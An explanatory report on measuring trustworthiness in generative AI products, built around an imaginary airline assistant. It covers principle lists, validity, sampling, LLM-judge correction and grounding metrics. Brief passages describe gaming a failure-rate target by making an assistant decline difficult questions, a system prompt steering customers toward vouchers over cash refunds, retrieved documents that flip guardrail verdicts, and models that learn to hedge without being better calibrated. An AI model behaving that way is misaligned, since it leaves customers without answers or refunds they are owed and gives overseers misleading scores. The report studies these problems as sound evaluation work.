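# Operationalising trustworthiness principles for generative AI products

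## The principles, and what a generative AI product consists of

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Most commercial products built on them contain a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text with plausible words. Sellers describe these products as accurate, safe, transparent and empowering. These principles name desirable qualities but do not specify what a particular product must do. Operationalising a principle means turning it into definitions, controls and measurements that can show whether a product meets it.

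An imaginary airline has an assistant on its website and in its app that answers customers' questions about baggage, refunds and missed connections, using the airline's policy pages. It handles 200,000 conversations a month. If one in a hundred contains a wrong answer, the assistant misinforms 2,000 customers a month. At three minutes per conversation, staff would need 10,000 hours a month to read them all. The airline can therefore learn how good the assistant is only by measuring samples of conversations, and it must first decide what "good" means.

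### A typical vendor's list, and three public ones

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, published its list early. In February 2023, Goldman and Baxter (2023), in *Generative AI*, set out five guidelines for the company:

- **Accuracy.** Give results that users can verify, signal uncertainty, and help users check an answer, for instance by citing sources.
- **Safety.** Reduce bias, toxicity and harmful output through assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and protect personal information in training data.
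- **Honesty.** Respect where data came from, obtain consent to use it, and disclose that an AI made the content when no person stands between the system and the reader.
- **Empowerment.** Find the right balance between automating a task and supporting the human who does it, and make the tools accessible to everyone.
- **Sustainability.** Prefer a model of the right size to the largest one, to cut carbon emissions.

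Some of the wording has since changed from aims to statements of fact. Goldman and Baxter wrote "We need to deliver verifiable results" and "We need to respect data provenance". In the company's newsroom copy, Salesforce's *Generative AI* (2023), last modified in March 2025, these became "We deliver verifiable results" and "we respect data provenance". Such statements need evidence, but neither copy gives a measurement for any of the five guidelines. A follow-up article by Salesforce also renamed honesty "transparency", and under that heading it describes pop-up disclaimers, product documentation and usage guidance. It does not mention consent to use data there, although consent was half of the original guideline.

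Public bodies have also drawn up lists. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, adopted five "values-based principles" in 2019. It updated them in 2024 with generative AI in mind, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for the European Union, sets out seven requirements. The four lists correspond roughly as follows.

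| Salesforce | NIST | OECD | High-Level Expert Group on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Valid and reliable | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Robustness, security and safety; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
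| Honesty, later transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability | Transparency; privacy and data governance |
| Empowerment | None by name | None by name | Human agency and oversight |
| Sustainability | None by name | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being |
| None by name | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability |

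The bottom row, accountability, matters most to a buyer. All three public lists include it. For the High-Level Expert Group on AI, it means that outsiders can audit the system and that people it harms can obtain redress. Salesforce's five principles do not include accountability, though they build on an older set that the company calls its Trusted AI Principles.

Frameworks can also use the same word to mean different things. NIST, following an international standard, defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Salesforce's safety guideline is mainly about bias, toxic language and personal data. An airline assistant that gives the wrong deadline for a refund claim could pass every toxicity test and still cost a family several hundred euros. The airline has to decide whether that is a failure of safety or of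 accuracy before it can count either kind.

A company has to consider the items on such a list together. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, and it warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. It also expects trade-offs. For example, the airline could eliminate nearly all wrong answers by having the assistant decline every non-trivial question, but the assistant would then be useless to customers. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Its list may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision, and the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the institute to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change.

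Sustainability is the easiest of Salesforce's five principles to state as a quantity, which for the airline would be emissions per resolved conversation. Someone would have to measure the electricity one conversation uses, including calls to the model, search tools and filters, then add the data centre's overhead and multiply by the carbon intensity of the local grid. The total should also include a fair share of the emissions from training the model and making the hardware, while water for cooling should be counted separately. The "right-sized model" guideline also calls for comparing the chosen model with a smaller one that answers the same questions equally well. Salesforce puts the electricity for training a large language model at up to 10 gigawatt-hours, about what 1,000 American households use in a year, and reports "net zero residual emissions" across its value chain. The first figure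 describes models in general and the second is a company-wide accounting claim, so the airline couldn't use either to determine what its assistant emits.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness. They define trust as a person's subjective estimate, made now, of the probability that a system will later behave as that person prefers. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and consists of what it can actually do. Trust ought to track trustworthiness, though vendors often write as if trust were the goal. People can rely on a product more or less than it deserves.

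Suppose the airline's assistant gets 97 of 100 baggage questions right but only 80 of 100 refund questions. A customer who gets three good answers about suitcases and expects the same quality on refunds trusts the assistant too much. Another customer, who waits forty minutes on the telephone to ask about the size of a cabin bag, trusts it too little. Better advertising would help the second customer but harm the first. Zhu and colleagues trace such mismatches between trust and reliability to people's numeracy, prior beliefs and expectations, and to the behaviour they happen to observe. They add that a system's own characteristics play only a minor role in whether people trust it, compared with factors such as regulation and general familiarity with AI. A company can therefore raise trust without improving its product.

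The difference between trust and trustworthiness affects which numbers count as evidence. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and a European industry association, cites the standards body ISO's definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a demonstrable, verifiable and measurable way. Trust is harder to measure, and according to the paper, practitioners often rely on proxies such as user engagement and customer complaints. These are weak evidence of trustworthiness. A traveller who believes a wrong answer about a refund has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, and may never connect the missing money to the answer.

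People also use "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" interchangeably. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) uses the first for process, the steps an organisation takes as it designs, builds and runs a system, and the second for outcomes that somebody outside the organisation can verify. The paper draws a comparison with cars. Good engineering practice gives buyers a reason to expect a safe car, but they rely on standards, tests, certificates and the model's record on the road rather than the dealer's word. The distinction is useful, though the paper's argument for independent certification needs more scrutiny because it comes from the Digital Trust Council. For example, "We red-team our models" describes a process, while "In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, reviewers found eleven wrong answers about refunds" describes an outcome, or something close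 to one.

### What happens to one question

Suppose the airline moves a customer's flight by five hours, and she asks its assistant for a refund. At least seven parts of the product are involved in answering her.

The *interface*, here a chat window, takes her message. A *guardrail*, a filter outside the model, checks the message for abuse, personal data or attempts to manipulate the assistant, and can block it or pass it to a person. A search tool then picks passages that seem relevant from the airline's policy pages. These *retrieved documents* go to the *model* with her question and a set of standing *instructions*. Engineers call the instructions a system prompt, and *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing them, describes them as the main way to turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. The airline's instructions might require the model to answer only from the retrieved passages,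 keep a friendly tone and hand over to staff when a customer mentions a medical emergency. The model drafts a reply, a second guardrail checks the draft, and the interface shows it with a link to the policy page. The *logs* record the exchange. *Staff* take over the conversations that the assistant passes on, review samples of the logs and keep the policy pages up to date.

Different organisations supply these parts. One company trained the model; a software vendor combined it with search, filters and a chat window; and the airline wrote the policies and made the assistant available to the public. The first two are developers, who build the model or the product, and the airline is the deployer, who puts it to use with customers or staff. NIST notes that developers and deployers may see the characteristics of trustworthiness differently. The model's developer may value a high score on a general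 knowledge test, while the airline cares about its own refund rules, which that test does not cover.

### Why a test of the model does not test the product

A product can be less accurate than the model it uses, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the model answers correctly 98% of the time when it has the right passage. The search tool finds that passage for 90% of questions, 97% of the policy pages are current, and the guardrails allow 99% of correct answers through. If a failure at any point spoils the answer and the failures are independent, the share of customers who receive a correct answer is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 85%, compared with 98% in a test of the model alone.

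The parts of a real product do not fail independently either. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool feeds documents to a model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examined how adding such documents to the text a guardrail judges affects its verdict. With five documents added to a harmless question, the guardrails that check users' questions changed their verdict in about 14% of cases on average. Most of the changes were corrections, but about a third went from right to wrong, or roughly one harmless question in twenty. A deployer who tested the guardrail without documents would not have seen these changes.

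*AISPA* points out that a well-behaved model can still work against its users if the system prompt instructs it to put engagement ahead of accuracy, and that companies rarely show users the prompt. For example, without changing the model, an airline could instruct its assistant to offer vouchers first and mention cash refunds only when a customer insists.

The most direct evidence comes from *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which put the same 401 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the public ChatGPT website and through the programming interface (API) that developers and most testers use. The researchers asked each question three times by each route with web search on, and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses. On SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety, the website scored 85.9% without search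 and the API 88.5%. With search on, the website scored higher, at 84.4% against 80.6%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the API scored slightly higher with search on or off, but by margins small enough to be chance. Up to 21% of questions got different answers across three identical attempts.

The sources differed far more than the scores. When both routes had search, only 4% of the web addresses they cited appeared in both. This is the more worrying result for the airline, because its assistant's claim to accuracy depends entirely on the pages it draws on. The study covers only one vendor and uses multiple-choice questions rather than customer conversations. Encarnación and colleagues also deliberately left each route as its users would find it, so the results don't show which layer of the website caused the differences. They do show that a score obtained through the API may not hold for the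 product people use.

Some failures lie outside the software. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for turning test results into deployment decisions, starts from the premise that such a decision concerns a system. It points out that a model with a good benchmark score may still have access to a payment tool or read text from unreliable sources. Reviewers may also approve its actions without really checking them, and the company may have put no one in charge of monitoring it. The last two are facts about staff, so no number of questions put to a model would reveal them.

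### What companies do with such principles

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and then in other disciplines, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers, with a cut-off of August 2025. They read all 161 papers without help from generative AI. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments.

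Practice has improved in many ways. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and testing for bias tended to start with one enthusiast or a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, in-house testing procedures and routine documentation, and for some staff this documentation now counts towards performance targets. Practitioners once had not heard of the available toolkits, but now they adapt them to their own work. More of them also involve users in testing, though usually after the main features are fixed.

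Despite these gains, obstacles remain. More than 120 of the papers report that even the people responsible for this work often lack the expertise for it, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used selected results to argue that a model was fair. Over 100 papers find the available guidelines and tools too abstract for daily use. One of these, a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that their organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that big technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines do not correspond to particular stages of development. Salesforce's five guidelines, as published, do not correspond to particular stages either.

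The review has two limitations. First, its evidence is mostly what practitioners say about their own work, so it can show that companies have more roles, documents and procedures, but it can hardly show whether their products have become more trustworthy. Deng and colleagues themselves warn of "symbolic compliance", in which paperwork increases but the risks remain the same. Second, five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, inside the industry under study, although the review discusses that industry's failings frankly.

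There is even less evidence for generative AI. Most of the 161 studies concern older systems that predict or classify, such as credit scoring, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether findings about documentation, expertise and accountability apply to generative AI. The few studies of generative products suggest added difficulties. Practitioners struggle to define a "fair" output when a system can write almost anything, and those who build conversational assistants find that existing toolkits, made for classifiers, do not help them assess invented facts or an inappropriate tone. Responsibility is also divided along a supply chain. The company that trained the airline's model may never see what travellers ask, and the airline knows little about the design decisions behind the model.

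## How a principle becomes something that can be measured

For more than fifty years, social scientists have measured abstract concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI should use the same method.

### From a word to a score

The method, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition that links the word to things an observer could find. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces a score, such as rules for annotators, a classifier or a language model acting as judge. The *measurements* are the scores.

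The main example is text that demeans social groups. As a background concept, it covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. An evaluator might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to text that has dehumanising or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about a given sentence, so the evaluator turns to research in sociolinguistics and social psychology. This research describes recognisable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a count of how often it occurs in one output, and the sum of the counts is the extent of demeaning text in that output. This completes the definition, before anyone has chosen a measurement tool.

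The evaluator next chooses a measuring instrument. If people do the counting, sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the three groups have experience of them, and crowdworkers cost the least but need the most training. All of them need written rules with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find out where they disagree. The evaluator must also decide which outputs to score. Outputs from ordinary use show what a typical user is likely to meet, while outputs from deliberate attacks are more useful for designing defences.

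Developers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without explicitly defining the concept. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping that offer only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts. With an explicit definition, people can debate whether the definition is right separately from whether the instrument matches it. People who can't read code can take part in the debate about the definition.

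For the airline, "accurate" might mean that every statement about an entitlement, deadline or amount agrees with the policy page in force that day, and that the answer includes every condition that would change what the customer should do. An answer that offers a voucher but leaves out the cash refund would meet the first requirement and fail the second. The second requirement is open to argument, and a lawyer, a call-centre manager and a passengers' association could settle whether to include it before anyone builds a test.

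### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. An abstract concept has no agreed set of true scores to compare with, so evaluators have to collect several kinds of evidence, of which Wallach and colleagues list seven.

| Kind of validity | One-line test | Applied to demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs. |
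| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and does the instrument follow the definition? | Disabled people point out that calling them "inspirational" is missing; an audit finds a bug that drops one count from the total. |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with those of a validated instrument for the same or a similar concept? | Compare the annotators' counts with those of a classifier trained on the same patterns. |
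| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from scores for a different concept? | Check that text which is merely hostile or gloomy does not score high. |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm something already known about the concept? | Demeaning text is a common source of complaints, so the scores should show that link. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict a related fact outside the definition? | High-scoring outputs should tend to follow requests that mention the groups. |
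| Consequential | What happens to people because of the measurement? | A filter built on the scores may suppress disabled users' accounts of their own lives. |

Face validity is the easiest to check, but it is the weakest evidence because it is a matter of opinion. Content validity often fails where part of a concept is hard to score automatically. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that might count only whether tool calls succeed. Wallach and colleagues ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result, though they set no pass mark. They also ask for a new check whenever an instrument is used in a new setting. For example, a toxicity classifier that works well on forum posts may do badly on messages from stranded passengers.

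Published tests often lack such evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that this makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That judgement is too harsh for a test a buyer uses only to drop the weakest of ten models, but fair for one a vendor cites as proof of safety.

### What a team needs besides a score

A valid score changes nothing in the product by itself. The airline also needs a threshold, a control, an owner and a record.

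The threshold is the value at which the airline acts, and the team should set it before seeing any results. One example is "fewer than 1% of conversations contain a wrong statement about refunds", along with how certain the team must be that this is true. The control is the action taken when the threshold isn't met, such as having the assistant pass all refund questions to staff until the fault is fixed. The owner is a named person who is responsible for the monitor and has the authority to order that action.

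The record lets someone else check the result or reproduce it a year later. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to keep the full logs of the model under test and of any model that grades it, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) adds 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge, including which prompts the team tried and discarded and what harm a wrong evaluation could do. If the failure rate of the airline's assistant halves in May, the record would show whether the assistant improved or somebody reworded the judge's instructions in April.

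### How many conversations to read

Suppose the airline's staff read 299 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, each conversation would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance of 299 sound ones in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. A rate of 1% or higher would thus produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The airline can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit *p* after *n* conversations without a failure solves

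(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, called the "rule of three", gives 300 conversations, while the exact formula gives 299. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

At three minutes each, 299 conversations take about 15 hours to read. Finding no failures in them supports only a modest claim, since a rate just under 1% still means nearly 2,000 failures a month. To support a limit of 0.1%, staff would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a failure. A single failure among the 299 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, so a team that wants to allow for one failure and still claim less than 1% has to read 473. The team must choose the number beforehand, because if it keeps drawing new samples, it will eventually get one with no failures.

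The calculation assumes that every conversation in the period has the same chance of selection, independently of the others. Reading every conversation from one quiet Tuesday would not meet this condition, because storms and strikes bring different questions. The result applies only to the period sampled, and carries over to later months only if the product, the policy pages and the customers' questions stay much the same. It also applies to all types of question taken together. If only 30 of the 299 conversations were about refunds, the limit for refunds is about 10%.

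The readers must also recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that "zero events" means little unless you know how thoroughly anyone looked. If the airline's readers catch only 80% of failures, finding none in the sample supports a limit of about 1.25%.

NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations. If the airline's staff write 299 questions themselves and the assistant answers all of them correctly, the 1% limit does not follow, because the staff did not draw the questions at random from what customers ask. Before launch, there are no customer questions to draw from. Wallach and colleagues point out that replaying questions from an older chatbot is a poor substitute, since what people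 type depends on the replies they have just received. Simulated customers can provide the questions instead, but someone then has to show that they behave like real ones.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Reading is slow, so many companies have a language model grade the answers. Such a judge could go through all 200,000 conversations, but it makes mistakes of two kinds. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true failure rate, the share it flags is

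flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for *p* gives

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 10% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. With one answer per conversation, the judge flags 20,000 answers a month, of which about 10,600 are bad and 9,400 are fine. It misses about 1,200 bad ones. False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer, which a later section covers.

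Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add the uncertainty. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, which come from a *calibration set* of answers that both people and the judge have graded. If the judge grades *n* answers and the calibration set holds *b* bad and *g* good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

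[flagged × (1 − flagged)/n + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/b + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/g] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

When failures are rare, the third term dominates. With 100 bad and 100 good answers in the calibration set, the 95% interval around the airline's 5.9% runs from zero to about 10%, even if the judge grades every answer from the month. Increasing the good answers to 1,000 narrows it to between 4.3% and 7.4%. Most of the human effort should therefore go into confirming good answers. The bad answers must not all come from those the judge flagged, because its sensitivity would then look perfect.

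The judge may not be worth using for a single estimate. If staff counted the failures in 1,100 random conversations, their margin of error at this failure rate would be about 1.4 percentage points, slightly better than the 1.6 points they get by using 1,100 conversations to calibrate the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the seven judges they examined beat the same number of human labels used alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

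The judge becomes more useful when the airline repeats the measurement every month, because the correction still works if the share of bad answers changes. However, the judge's error rates must stay the same, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they may not. When one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model, barely better than the 1.00 of a coin toss, and to 1.38 for the other. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a single calibration for both models made the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. The airline should therefore recalibrate whenever it changes its model.

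*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested consistency by asking judges the same question repeatedly, and found that their verdict on which of two answers was better changed 13.6% of the time on average. Even a perfectly consistent judge can be useless if it gives the same verdict whatever it is shown. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made some edits that should not alter the verdict, such as a change of tone, and some small edits that should, such as turning "may improve" into "improves". At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were worse at noticing when a claim had become more certain than when it had been widened to cover more cases. This is worrying for the airline,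 where the difference between "you may be entitled to a refund" and "you are entitled to a refund" can be worth several hundred euros.

NAAIMES recommends checking a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. This check is necessary, but high agreement can mislead. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of graded answers, with a program that used only surface features of the text. Pairs of answers that differ in one important detail make a harder test. Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with violent content.

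### An audit that produced its own result

A measuring instrument can also create the effect it appears to detect. In January 2026, the first version of a paper reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey articles about language models matched no existing work, and presented this as a sign that invented references were widespread. After a reader asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

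The original program extracted citations from PDF files. When the conversion to text lost the space after a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), the program read the following words as part of the DOI. The lookup then failed, and the program recorded the DOI as invented. It also appears to have treated fragments of tables as citations, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 articles. For the re-audit, İlter read the reference lists from the articles' source files, recorded "not found" separately from "could not check", and reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand. Thirteen of the 9,012 references were fabricated (0.14%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.25%).

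Of the 939 citations that the first audit flagged as phantoms, 652 led to the cited work and none was a fabrication. The audit also missed all thirteen real fabrications, including four in an article it processed. The correction formula could not have corrected the audit's result, because it works only if the judge flags bad items more often than good ones. Checking twenty flagged citations by hand would very probably have exposed the problem. An AI assistant drafted the verdicts behind the new figure and no second person checked them independently, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

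The airline could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose its refund deadlines are in a PDF table and the conversion to text drops a row. A judge that compares answers with the converted text will flag correct answers that rely on that row as unsupported. The assistant's groundedness score (covered in the next section) will then fall, although the assistant has not changed.

### Contested values, and scores that become targets

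Some critics reject any attempt to measure ethical principles. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that attempts to benchmark ethics fail, and will continue to fail, because they assume without argument that ethics is objective. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a related point about tests built from people's choices in moral dilemmas. These tests measure what people accept, but researchers present the results as a measure of what is right. Similarly, a survey in which 90% of customers call the airline's assistant fair measures customers' opinions of the assistant rather than its fairness.

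The first of these papers suggests speaking of values and stating whose they are. A systematized concept does both. An earlier version of the paper's argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), contrasts two definitions of hate speech: speech that promotes violence, and speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A company can measure either one, provided it states which. The disagreement remains, but outsiders can see which definition the company chose. Chehbouni and colleagues go further and have evaluators ask "Should the concept be evaluated at all?", and the answer may be no.

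This reply is convincing for narrow claims, such as the share of refund answers that leave out the cash option. It does not justify a single "trust score" that adds together safety, transparency and empowerment, because sampling cannot determine how many points of one principle are worth a point of another.

The other objection is that people distort a measure once they have a reason to improve the result. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when governments used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks. Models may have seen the test questions in training, and companies may publish only their best results. *Machine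 Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" without becoming any better at judging when it is wrong. NAAIMES describes a subtler distortion, in which automated grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score.

At the airline, a bonus for a low failure rate would give the team a reason to make the assistant decline difficult questions. Also measuring the share of questions it resolves would reveal this. *Machine Psychometrics* recommends tests that keep changing and include adversarial cases, and NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep the data for the final score separate from the tuning data. These precautions slow the distortion but don't stop it. The airline should still measure, because otherwise 200,000 conversations a month would go unexamined, but it should not let the team that earns the bonus choose the sample or grade it.

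## Accuracy and grounding answers in sources

When an assistant gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, the cause may be an old policy page, a failed search or an invention by the model. Each cause needs a different repair, and a single accuracy score does not tell them apart. It helps to separate four properties:

- *Truth.* The claim agrees with the facts, which for the airline means the policy in force that day.
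- *Groundedness.* The documents that the search tool gave the model support the claim.
- *Citation support.* The source that the answer cites for the claim supports it.
- *Declining.* The product says that it cannot answer when its documents contain no support.

### Where errors enter

Companies usually ground answers through retrieval-augmented generation. If the customer whose flight moved by five hours asks, "Can I get my money back?", the answer she gets depends on seven steps, each of which can add its own kind of error.

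1. Staff write the policy pages and should keep them current. If a page is old or contradicts another page, every later step can work perfectly and the answer will still be false.
2. A program converts the pages to text and cuts the text into passages. A cut can separate a rule from its exception, so that "refunds for changes of more than three hours" ends up in one passage and "except on tickets bought with points" in the next.
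3. Another program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places passages with similar meanings close together. If this program runs once a week, the assistant may go on using a policy that the airline changed on Monday.
4. The search tool compares the customer's question with the stored passages and fetches the closest few. "My money back" may bring up the rules for customers who cancel by choice, while the passage on schedule changes just misses the cut.
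5. The model writes an answer from the passages. It may add something it learned in training, merge two rules or drop a condition.
6. The model, or a separate program, attaches links. A link may lead to the wrong page, or to a page on the right topic that does not contain the claim.
7. The model or a guardrail decides whether the passages are good enough to answer from. A lenient check lets guesses through, and a strict one turns away customers whose questions the pages do answer.

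Someone who sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the search failed or the model generated unsupported content. The airline's logs therefore need to include the retrieved passages and the version of each page, as well as the conversation.

### One answer with five claims

Suppose the assistant's reply to the customer makes five claims, three of them with a link.

| Claim | True? | Do the retrieved pages support it? | Link |
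|---|---|---|---|
| You can have a full refund, because the flight moved by more than three hours. | Yes | Yes | Refund page, which supports the claim |
| You have 60 days to apply. | No, the limit is now 30 days | Yes, because the page is out of date | Refund page, which supports the claim |
| The refund includes seat and baggage fees. | Yes | Yes | Baggage allowance page, which does not mention refunds |
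| The money goes back to the card you paid with. | Yes | Yes | None |
| Most refunds arrive within seven working days. | Yes | No | None |

The four usual measures are then:

- truth = true claims / all claims = 4/5 = 80%
- groundedness = claims that the retrieved pages support / all claims = 4/5 = 80%
- citation precision = links that support their claim / all links = 2/3 = 67%
- citation recall = claims that their own link supports / all claims = 2/5 = 40%

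Truth and groundedness have the same score, but only three of the five claims are both true and grounded. The customer could lose her refund because of the false 60-day deadline, yet that claim counts as a success for groundedness, citation precision and citation recall. If she follows the link to check, she will find the same deadline on the page.

An answer's scores can improve while the error that harms the customer remains. If the airline removes the unsupported claim about seven working days, groundedness rises to 100% and truth falls to 75%. If it also links each remaining claim to the passage that supports it, citation precision and recall both reach 100%. Three of the four measures are then perfect, but the customer still misses her deadline. Only a comparison with the policy in force would reveal the mistake. That comparison needs someone who knows the policy, whereas a program can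 estimate groundedness from the logs alone, so groundedness is easier to report.

### What a groundedness benchmark measures

Google's FACTS Grounding v2 is a current benchmark for grounding answers in sources. Each test item contains a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge every answer separately, and the score is the average of their verdicts. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. Evasive answers also fail, because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. One example is answering a question about why revenue fell by mentioning unspecified "challenges".

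Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in December 2025, at 74.2%. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for the older GPT-5. An airline that upgrades its model should therefore measure groundedness again.

The judges make many mistakes, so these scores do not mean that even the best model invents something in a quarter of its answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 320 answers. Their figures imply that the Gemini judge caught about 49% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 17% of the grounded ones, while the GPT-5 judge caught about 68% and wrongly failed 27%. At those error rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a product misleads people.

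It also treats the document as correct. Under its all-or-nothing rule, the airline's five-claim answer fails only because it includes a true and harmless sentence about seven working days. Without that sentence, the answer would pass even though it gives the wrong deadline.

### Citations that do not support their claims

In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how well public chatbots use their sources. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing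 problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

The four products had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18% to 22% of answers. Rates of significant sourcing problems varied much more, at 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may explain part of Gemini's result. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, often crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. An airline that instructs its assistant to "answer from our policy pages" could likewise get answers that say "according to our policy" without linking to a policy page.

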